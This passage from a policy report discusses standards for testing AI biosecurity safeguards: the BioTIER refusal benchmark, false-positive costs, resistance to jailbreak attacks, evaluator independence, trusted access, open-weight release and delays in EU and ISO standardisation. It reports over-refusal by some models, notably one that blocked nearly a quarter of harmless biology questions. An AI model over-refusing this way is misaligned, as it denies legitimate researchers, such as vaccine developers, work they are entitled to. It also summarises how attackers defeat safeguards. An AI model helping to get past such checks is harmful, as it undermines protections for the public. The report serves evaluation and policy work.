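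The third recommendation would prevent a misleading average. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, stops 95 of 100 misuse attempts on its own chat service but only 60 of 100 on a partner's platform that lacks its filters. The average is 77.5, but attackers can choose the platform, so 60 is the figure that matters. The working group on biological evaluations that NTI runs with Concordia AI similarly counts safeguards as part of the system under test (NTI, 2026).

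The fourth recommendation concerns the width of the capability tiers. A model that barely crosses a developer's lower biological threshold can require the same safeguards as one that almost reaches the upper threshold, although the second is much more dangerous.

GovAI points out that current evaluations focus on the model and largely neglect access controls and monitoring after release. Its preliminary framework sets out the questions evaluators would need to ask about the safeguards as a whole, and sketches how they could combine the answers into "safeguard levels". Each level would indicate which threat actors the safeguards are adequate against.

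For example, level 1 might mean that safeguards hold against a novice with a free account, level 2 against a trained biologist with several months to spare, and level 3 against an organised group that can buy stolen accounts. Larch could then offer a model at level 1 if it would help only novices, but would need level 3 if the model could help an organised group. The levels would also let a buyer or regulator compare companies that use different safeguards. Choosing a rule for combining scores is the hard part, because a simple average would let a high score for refusals offset a complete lack of monitoring.

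Official guidance does not yet provide a common measure for testing safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for third-party evaluators in July but excluded safeguard testing.

### The BioTIER benchmark

SecureBio released a candidate for GovAI's shared benchmark in July 2026. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 questions in three sets. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the questions by hand and checked them in three rounds of review.

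| Set | Questions | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Nobody except specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | Everyone |

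SecureBio put each question ten times to 52 models from ten developers. Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were also among those tested, then voted on whether each answer contained the substance of what the user asked for. Warnings and disclaimers made no difference to the vote.

Models should refuse to answer the 398 questions in the first two sets for the general public. Refusal rates on these questions ranged from 5.6 per cent to 96.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98 per cent. It mostly made mistakes on questions close to the boundary, so it was not refusing biology questions in general.

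Stronger safeguards do not always reduce a model's usefulness this much. When SecureBio retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, the model's refusal rate on the dangerous questions had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent since May, while its results on harmless questions had changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Google seems to have added a filter outside the model. Over the same period, the refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2 to 68.0 per cent for Grok 4.20, and stayed at about 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. A certificate issued in May would have been badly out of date for three of these four models by July, even though their names had not changed. A standard would need to require a date on every result and a new test whenever a developer changes its safeguards.

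BioTIER also exposed the same gap in many developers' safeguards. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, accounted for more than 40 per cent of the dangerous questions that each of the four most cautious models failed to refuse. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme. A benchmark can help developers close such a gap, but if they all build safeguards around the same benchmark, they may all miss whatever it leaves out.

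The scores measure a model's refusal policy, not the danger it poses. A weak model that gives useless answers to everything scores worse than a capable one that refuses most questions and gives expert help with the rest. SecureBio's policy article about Fable says BioTIER checks whether models still refuse when users heavily disguise their requests. The questions do vary in tone and framing, but Marshall and colleagues say they did not test deliberate attacks, long conversations or languages other than English.

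SecureBio keeps some questions private so that it can detect whether a developer has trained its model on the rest. Several AI companies helped fund BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues say funders had no role in the questions or the analysis.

### How many researchers a false-positive rate blocks

A safeguard's false-positive rate is the share of harmless questions it blocks. Suppose 50,000 researchers each ask Larch's model 20 harmless biology questions a week, or 1 million in total. Malicious users ask another 20 questions, and the safeguards stop 19 of them.

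| False-positive rate | Harmless questions blocked per week | Researchers blocked at least once | Total blocks for each dangerous question stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 990 (2%) | 54 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,100 (18%) | 527 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 32,100 (64%) | 2,633 |

The third column assumes that every question is equally likely to be blocked. If f is the false-positive rate, the chance that a researcher is blocked at least once in 20 questions is 1 − (1 − f)²⁰.

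In practice, the burden would fall mostly on people who study pathogens. If all 10,000 blocks at the 1 per cent rate fell on 1,000 virologists, each would have 10 of their 20 questions blocked, and the other 49,000 researchers would have none blocked. Larch could truthfully report that its safeguards let 99 per cent of harmless questions through, even though the model had become far less useful to the people developing vaccines. Companies should therefore report false positives by field as well as overall.

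False positives also make monitoring more expensive. If an employee spent five minutes on each blocked question, the 1 per cent rate would require about 835 hours of review a week, or 21 full-time staff. At 0.1 per cent, two people could do it.

BioTIER is too small to distinguish between these two rates. Even if a model answers all 144 harmless questions, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 different harmless questions with no refusals. Asking the same questions ten times does not solve this, because the repeats cover no new topics. Harmless questions are safe to publish and take fairly little effort to write, so a committee could easily supply enough of them.

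### Resistance to attack

A refusal benchmark mostly measures how a model responds to people who ask openly, but a determined attacker will try to get past its safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum standard for resisting such attempts and finds that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between leading models.

Cost and time are useful measures because they let a committee set different requirements for safeguards against a novice and an organised group. But a failed attack gives less reassurance than it seems to. None of the 30 people on Larch's red team got past its safeguards, yet the success rate among similar attackers could still be nearly 10 per cent.

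Attackers who succeed can also share their methods with others. If 1,000 attackers work separately and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A standard should therefore also measure how quickly a developer notices and fixes new weaknesses, which a test before release cannot show. Following GovAI's fifth recommendation, on reassessing safeguards after new findings, could provide some of this information.

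### AEF-1 and the independence of assessors

Developers usually decide who tests their safeguards and how much access the testers get. Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than they do consumer products, company accounts or food supplies.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for outside assessors called AEF-1. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025. SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and explains how it meets each part:

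- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for the model as the developer plans to release it, and for a version without safeguards. If its access was inadequate, its public report says so.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of an assessment, but never on terms that depend on the result. It discloses who paid.
- **Analytic autonomy.** It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text of its own reports.
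- **Transparency.** It reports which tests it ran, the settings, the results and the version of the model it used.
- **Sensitive information.** It withholds hazardous details and trade secrets, and indicates whether the omissions affect its conclusions. A developer cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

AEF-1 governs the conditions under which assessors work. Two assessors could follow it and still test the same safeguards with very different skill and effort, so it would complement a test method but could not replace one.

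*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 makes assessors look more independent than they are. AEF-1's employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, used to consult for it or have a pending job offer. AEF-1 requires assessors to disclose that a competitor owns them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces financial and staffing ties between the Forum's members and the AI industry.

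A revised standard could fix most of these problems with longer exclusion periods and fuller disclosure. Bak-Coleman's objection that assessors depend on the developer for future access would be harder to address. An assessor that publishes a harsh report may not get another invitation, even if it has carefully disclosed its funding. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, asks companies to embed several independent organisations and let them report their disagreements. That would make it harder to hide one critical assessor's findings, but the companies would still choose whom to invite.

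Someone other than the developer could make that choice, as in the pollution audits in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

AEF-1 may soon have an official counterpart in Europe. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be under the EU's Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office has since published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

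### Trusted access for vetted scientists

BioTIER's three sets of questions fit well with trusted access programmes, which relax some safeguards for vetted scientists. The model would answer the second set for verified researchers but still refuse the first. Questions about particularly dangerous regulated pathogens carry a separate label, so a developer could keep those restricted too.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 virologists join the programme and Larch stops blocking their harmless questions. The number of blocked questions falls from 10,000 to 2,000 a week, which reduces the overall false-positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent without loosening the safeguards for the public. But Larch has also created 800 accounts that are worth stealing. If 1 in 400 of them is compromised each year, attackers gain two accounts a year with few of the usual barriers to misuse.

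GovAI therefore recommends other oversight to compensate (recommendation 7). A developer could require a named project and a responsible person at the researcher's institution, keep logs, have a biologist review unusual activity, and end access when the project finishes. As with managed access to design tools, small institutions and independent researchers would find these requirements harder to meet. Scientists may also object to giving an AI company a record of their unpublished ideas. A standard could limit who may read the logs and bar the company from using them for its own research or to train models.

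Marshall and colleagues note that nobody has systematically introduced this kind of verification for AI and biosecurity. They expect problems with shared passwords, false identities and institutions that supervise their staff poorly. Even a perfect identity check cannot reveal someone's intentions.

Some specialists want trusted access to become the norm. SecureBio's article on Fable calls for a national standard that would keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. Chan and colleagues describe proposals to give qualified defenders privileged access to frontier models, so that people working on vaccines and disease surveillance benefit before attackers do. Both ideas would make vetting much more important. If a few companies controlled access to the best research tools, a scientist they wrongly rejected would need a way to appeal.

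### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of these measures stop working and refusal scores become less informative. In BioTIER, the best open-weight model refused only 47.1 per cent of the dangerous questions before anyone tampered with it.

A standard could still impose useful requirements before release. The most important is that the developer test the model without its safeguards, including after skilled testers have tried to retrain it, and base the release decision on the results. The developer could also filter hazardous material out of the training data. Removing knowledge after training offers less protection because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, users may be able to reverse it with modest effort. A staged release would also help, because the developer could run the model as a hosted service for a few months and look for signs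 of misuse before deciding whether to publish the weights.

Companies that host open-weight models for others could also have duties, since they can filter requests and monitor accounts as the original developer could. These safeguards would protect against people who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves, but not against a well-equipped group.

Opponents of open release argue that one permissive model can undermine everyone else's safeguards. In BioTIER, the least cautious model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely available. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months, less than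 the six months to a year that Zhang cites. The four-month figure comes from a general capability index, so the lag in biology could differ.

Defenders reply that open models have large benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to another company, and a university can study or adapt it without asking permission. Safety researchers also need access to weights to investigate how models store dangerous knowledge. Defenders add that a new release does little harm if similar models are already available, and BioTIER's results partly support this. If an existing model answers 95 per cent of the dangerous questions, another that does the same may add little harm.

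That reply holds only while the new model is no more capable than the old ones. BioTIER counts answers without checking whether they are correct, and a more capable model could give expert help in the same 379 answers where a weaker one would give vague or mistaken advice. A standard should therefore allow open release when tests of a model without its safeguards show little added danger, and require developers to withhold the weights when a model crosses a shared threshold. Most models would remain open under this rule, but developers and governments would first have to agree on the threshold.

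Even then, a developer outside the system could release an equally capable model later. The Frontier Model Forum expects safeguards on closed models to lose value as others catch up, so it considers protection beyond the models especially important. On this view, safeguards provide time, perhaps only a few months, for DNA suppliers to improve their screening and for health agencies to prepare for an outbreak.

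## Can standards bodies work fast enough, with the right people, and keep secrets?

Safeguards may provide only a few months of protection, while a standards committee usually needs years to agree on how to test them. Even a sound test of biological capability would fail as a standard if it came out too late for the models in use, if the wrong people wrote it, or if the published text revealed the questions.

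The competing views depend on standards bodies to different degrees. Supporters of a frontier standard need a committee to deliver one soon, as do supporters of laws that leave the technical detail to standards. Defenders of voluntary commitments expect companies to stay ahead of any committee. People who rely on general risk management standards can wait, because ISO/IEC 23894 already exists and contains no test that could go out of date.

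### Europe's late standards

The European Union has tried to write AI standards to a legal deadline. In 2023, before the AI Act became law, the European Commission first requested standards to support it. CEN and CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, was due to deliver them in 2025, which would have given companies time to prepare before the duties for high-risk systems began in August 2026.

Consensus took much longer than that. By September 2025, the risk management draft had received more than 1,300 comments and the quality management draft more than 1,100, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). At 20 comments per meeting, settling 1,300 would take 65 meetings. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. According to slides published by the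 Council of the EU, many of the experts who joined were also new to drafting standards.

ETUC reported that on 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee JTC 21, stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The freeze was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. The request covers high-risk systems, so the freeze would have applied to any proposal on biological misuse of general-purpose models.

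In mid-October, the boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. They asked for a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. If national members approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a final vote and address comments from the enquiry in the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

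Leaders of several of the projects protested within days. In a letter summarised in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. JTC 21's chair took account of the experts' concerns in a plan for carrying out the measures.

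The shortcut is easier to defend for a standard on record-keeping than for one on biological risk. The committee can fix a clumsy record-keeping clause in the next edition. But if an enquiry revealed that a biological test missed an important kind of misuse, publishing the test anyway could give developers legal protection for unsafe models until the committee revised the test.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should apply only once standards and other support were available. In the final amendment, lawmakers instead set later dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

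By July 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the main requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the standards on risk management, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and human oversight as still in development.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models was much quicker. Independent experts wrote it in under a year, without needing ballots of national standards bodies, and finished on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it supports took effect. For biology, this is a good reason to start with a code and turn its more settled parts into a standard later. It is also a reason not to make a legal duty wait for a standard, because anyone who wanted to delay the duty could then prolong the drafting.

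### Ten model releases in one drafting period

SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, a rate of at least one new model every three and a half months. At that rate, an ISO project that took its full 36 months would span ten or more releases from one company. Safeguards can change even faster. SecureBio recorded shifts in refusal rates within two months.

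A committee can keep up if it standardises the methods for running and reporting tests, which change slowly, and lets another body update the test questions and the score that triggers further testing. ISO already allows outside bodies to make such updates in other fields. For example, an outside agency maintains the list of currency codes in ISO 4217.

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed changes that would cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still too slow for a biological test. More usefully, the proposal would let the Commission make wider use of specifications from outside the official standards bodies, and let other organisations contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised. A biosecurity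 organisation with a tested method might qualify. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

### Who sits on the European committee

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. ETUC lists representatives of consumers, trade unions and small businesses, and groups that work on equality, children's rights and AI auditing. SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, took part through national delegations.

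People disagree about how much influence large companies have. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reports that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24). The European Commission cites a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

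Both could be right, because the companies' share would fall to 38 per cent if the 24 consultants described themselves as independent. The dispute depends partly on whom the consultants work for. Outsiders cannot find this out, because the membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts members from revealing one another's affiliations.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release the committee's minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it did not hold the experts' affiliations and that CEN and CENELEC were private organisations with their own rules. It also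 defended industry's role, saying that standards need people with technical knowledge and that companies are their main users.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her decision is summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission held the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to involve more of civil society. However, she encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

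The decision clears the Commission of wrongdoing but leaves the affiliations undisclosed for now. That would matter a great deal for a biological standard, because the choice of baseline can determine whether a developer may release a model. The public could not tell whether someone who argued for a lenient baseline was a disinterested expert or a consultant to a developer.

Formal membership also gives small organisations less influence than it appears to. In a presentation published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), the trade unions complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. The 34 national members hold the votes, and the unions do not have 34 experts to send to them. The unions can submit a formal opinion, but they said it has "limited teeth".

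The EU does pay grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. One of them, Small Business Standards, runs the working group drafting the standard on risk management. But none of the four has public health or biosecurity as its main purpose, so epidemiologists who wanted to join would have to find their own funding.

Law professor Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw want to take politically contested digital standards away from these committees and have the Commission preside over "common specifications" instead, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would make a public authority answerable for the text. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write such specifications for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the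 finished standards proved inadequate.

### Biologists in AI committees, and AI experts in biology committees

JTC 21 does not publish its members' affiliations, so outsiders cannot count the biologists on it, but there appear to be few. The committee's survey asked about country, gender, interests and familiarity with the AI Act, and ETUC's account of it does not mention biological expertise. None of the civil society groups that ETUC named at the Copenhagen meeting specialises in biosecurity.

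The international committees have a similar gap. SC 42 does not list TC 276, ISO's biotechnology committee, among its liaisons. An AI committee working alone could specify how many attempts a model gets at each question, but it might choose harmless laboratory tasks that require quite different skills from the dangerous ones. Biotechnologists would choose better tasks, but without AI experts they might test a model with a single simple prompt and miss most of what it can do. TC 276 will also need AI expertise for its DNA screening project, ISO 20688-3, because suppliers have to recognise sequences that AI tools have designed.

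SC 42 could fix this by forming a joint working group on biological risk with TC 276. It already has joint groups on finance and healthcare, and the healthcare group is working on terminology and plans a framework for evaluating the safety of generative AI. The new group could do the same for biological risk. It would need virologists, people who run trials with human participants, AI testers and biosafety officers. Many suitable specialists already test models for developers or governments, so they would need to disclose those contracts.

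### Test content that a standard cannot publish

Standards bodies' confidentiality rules do little to protect dangerous information. CEN and CENELEC bar participants from passing working documents to outsiders, mainly to protect copyright and commercial interests. But anyone in their 34 member countries can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and anyone can buy the finished standard. If a draft contained biological test questions, the public in those countries could read them before the vote.

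Some test questions, and especially their answers, could help a criminal if published. Developers could also train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores meaningless. Even a list of topics can be sensitive. SecureBio, for example, did not name the theme that most models failed to refuse in BioTIER. A published standard that told developers to fix that weakness would also reveal it to everyone else.

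A committee could separate the open and closed parts in at least three ways.

| Arrangement | What the public can read | What stays closed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public method with restricted test items | The procedure, the scoring and the pass mark | The questions and answers | Laboratories may hold sets of unequal difficulty |
| Attestation by a government institute | The requirement and the institute's statement | The evidence that the institute examined | Outsiders have to trust the institute |
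| Controlled annex | The main text | An annex for vetted readers | Members may have to vote on a text they cannot read |

Restricted test items suit benchmarks best, and NIST's monthly test for DNA suppliers already works in a similar way, but the sets have to be large. If a model can answer half the questions in a large bank, and two laboratories each test it on 200 questions drawn from that bank, chance alone could put their scores up to about 10 percentage points apart, at the 95 per cent level. With 1,000 questions each, the gap would shrink to between 4 and 5 points. Including some of the same questions in both sets would also help the laboratories compare their results.

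This arrangement could probably satisfy European law. The checklist the Commission uses to review harmonised standards requires tests to be reproducible and leave no room for arbitrary choices. Nobody could reproduce a company's results if it held the only set of questions, but several independent laboratories with equivalent sets could check one another's results.

Attestation, which STREAM already accepts for sensitive details, is better for evidence that does not fit a fixed test, such as a red team's successful attack or a detailed profile of a likely attacker. A standard would need to specify what the institute must examine, how long it has and what its statement must cover, because a buyer would learn almost nothing from "we reviewed the evidence". Governments may distrust one another's institutes, so two institutes from different countries could examine the most important cases.

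Controlled annexes fit the ISO process badly. National bodies can hardly reach consensus on a text their experts have not seen, and giving it to delegates from all of SC 42's member countries would defeat the purpose of restricting it. In Europe, the Court of Justice's ruling on access to harmonised standards could force disclosure, although EU rules on access to documents have a public security exception that might protect a biological annex. If the annex did stay secret, small developers might not be able to read part of a standard they wanted to meet. A few governments that already share classified information could use a controlled annex more easily than ISO could.

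### Safety institutes and smaller groups of countries

Most of these arrangements need a public body that understands both AI and biology. In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argued that the new government AI safety institutes were well placed to help because they had technical staff, official standing and contacts abroad. It rated three possible groupings by how quickly they could respond to changes in AI, how widely others would accept their standards, and how much expertise they had.

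| Grouping | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the Seoul Declaration, including the US, the UK and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad group like SC 42's membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

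The ratings are judgements made before any of the groupings had written a standard, and the high score for the Seoul countries' speed now looks optimistic. The work on shared thresholds that governments agreed to in Seoul slowed within a year, and the US institute never finished AI 800-1. A small group can work quickly while its governments agree on the aim, but an election can end that agreement and quickly stop the work.

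Low legitimacy also causes practical problems. If a dozen countries agreed on a biological threshold, developers elsewhere could ignore it and publish the weights of a model that exceeded it. China already participates in SC 42, and its participation matters particularly because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

Europe faces a milder version of the same choice. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticises the shortened European procedure and argues that international standards from SC 42 would not undermine the AI Act. Its argument is more convincing for a test method than for ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission found unsuitable for the Act.

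### Singapore's testing proposal

A government can develop a method at home and then take it to ISO, as Singapore has done. Its proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text. According to SmartCitiesWorld, the proposal builds on IMDA's earlier work, including its AI Verify Toolkit, its starter kit for testing applications, and its "sandbox", where companies try out ways of checking AI systems.

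The specification would contain requirements and guidance for benchmarks and red teaming, and ways to analyse and document the results. ISO includes safety in its scope. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that the aim is to make results reproducible and comparable across organisations and countries. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended the SC 42 meeting in Singapore that discussed the specification in April 2026, which gives it broader backing than a text from a few allied governments would have.

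ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 has not moved quickly so far. Its proposal stage ended in June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. The project started on 12 September, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* from DIN, Germany's standards body. A year after the proposal stage, ISO still listed it at the first step of drafting. This was despite Singapore having brought existing tools, and despite the document being a technical specification, which needs fewer ballots than a full standard.

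The project is also not specific to biology. A test of text answers would miss much of what happens when an AI agent operates a design tool, and tools that return protein structures are outside the project's scope.

Singapore's specification could still save time on a biological standard. SC 42 and TC 276 could jointly write a companion part that reused its general rules on running and documenting tests and added only what biology needs, such as expert baselines and the handling of restricted questions. Safety institutes could hold those questions and replace them as models improved. The companion part would need its own proposal and ballot, so work on it would have to begin well before Singapore's specification was finished.
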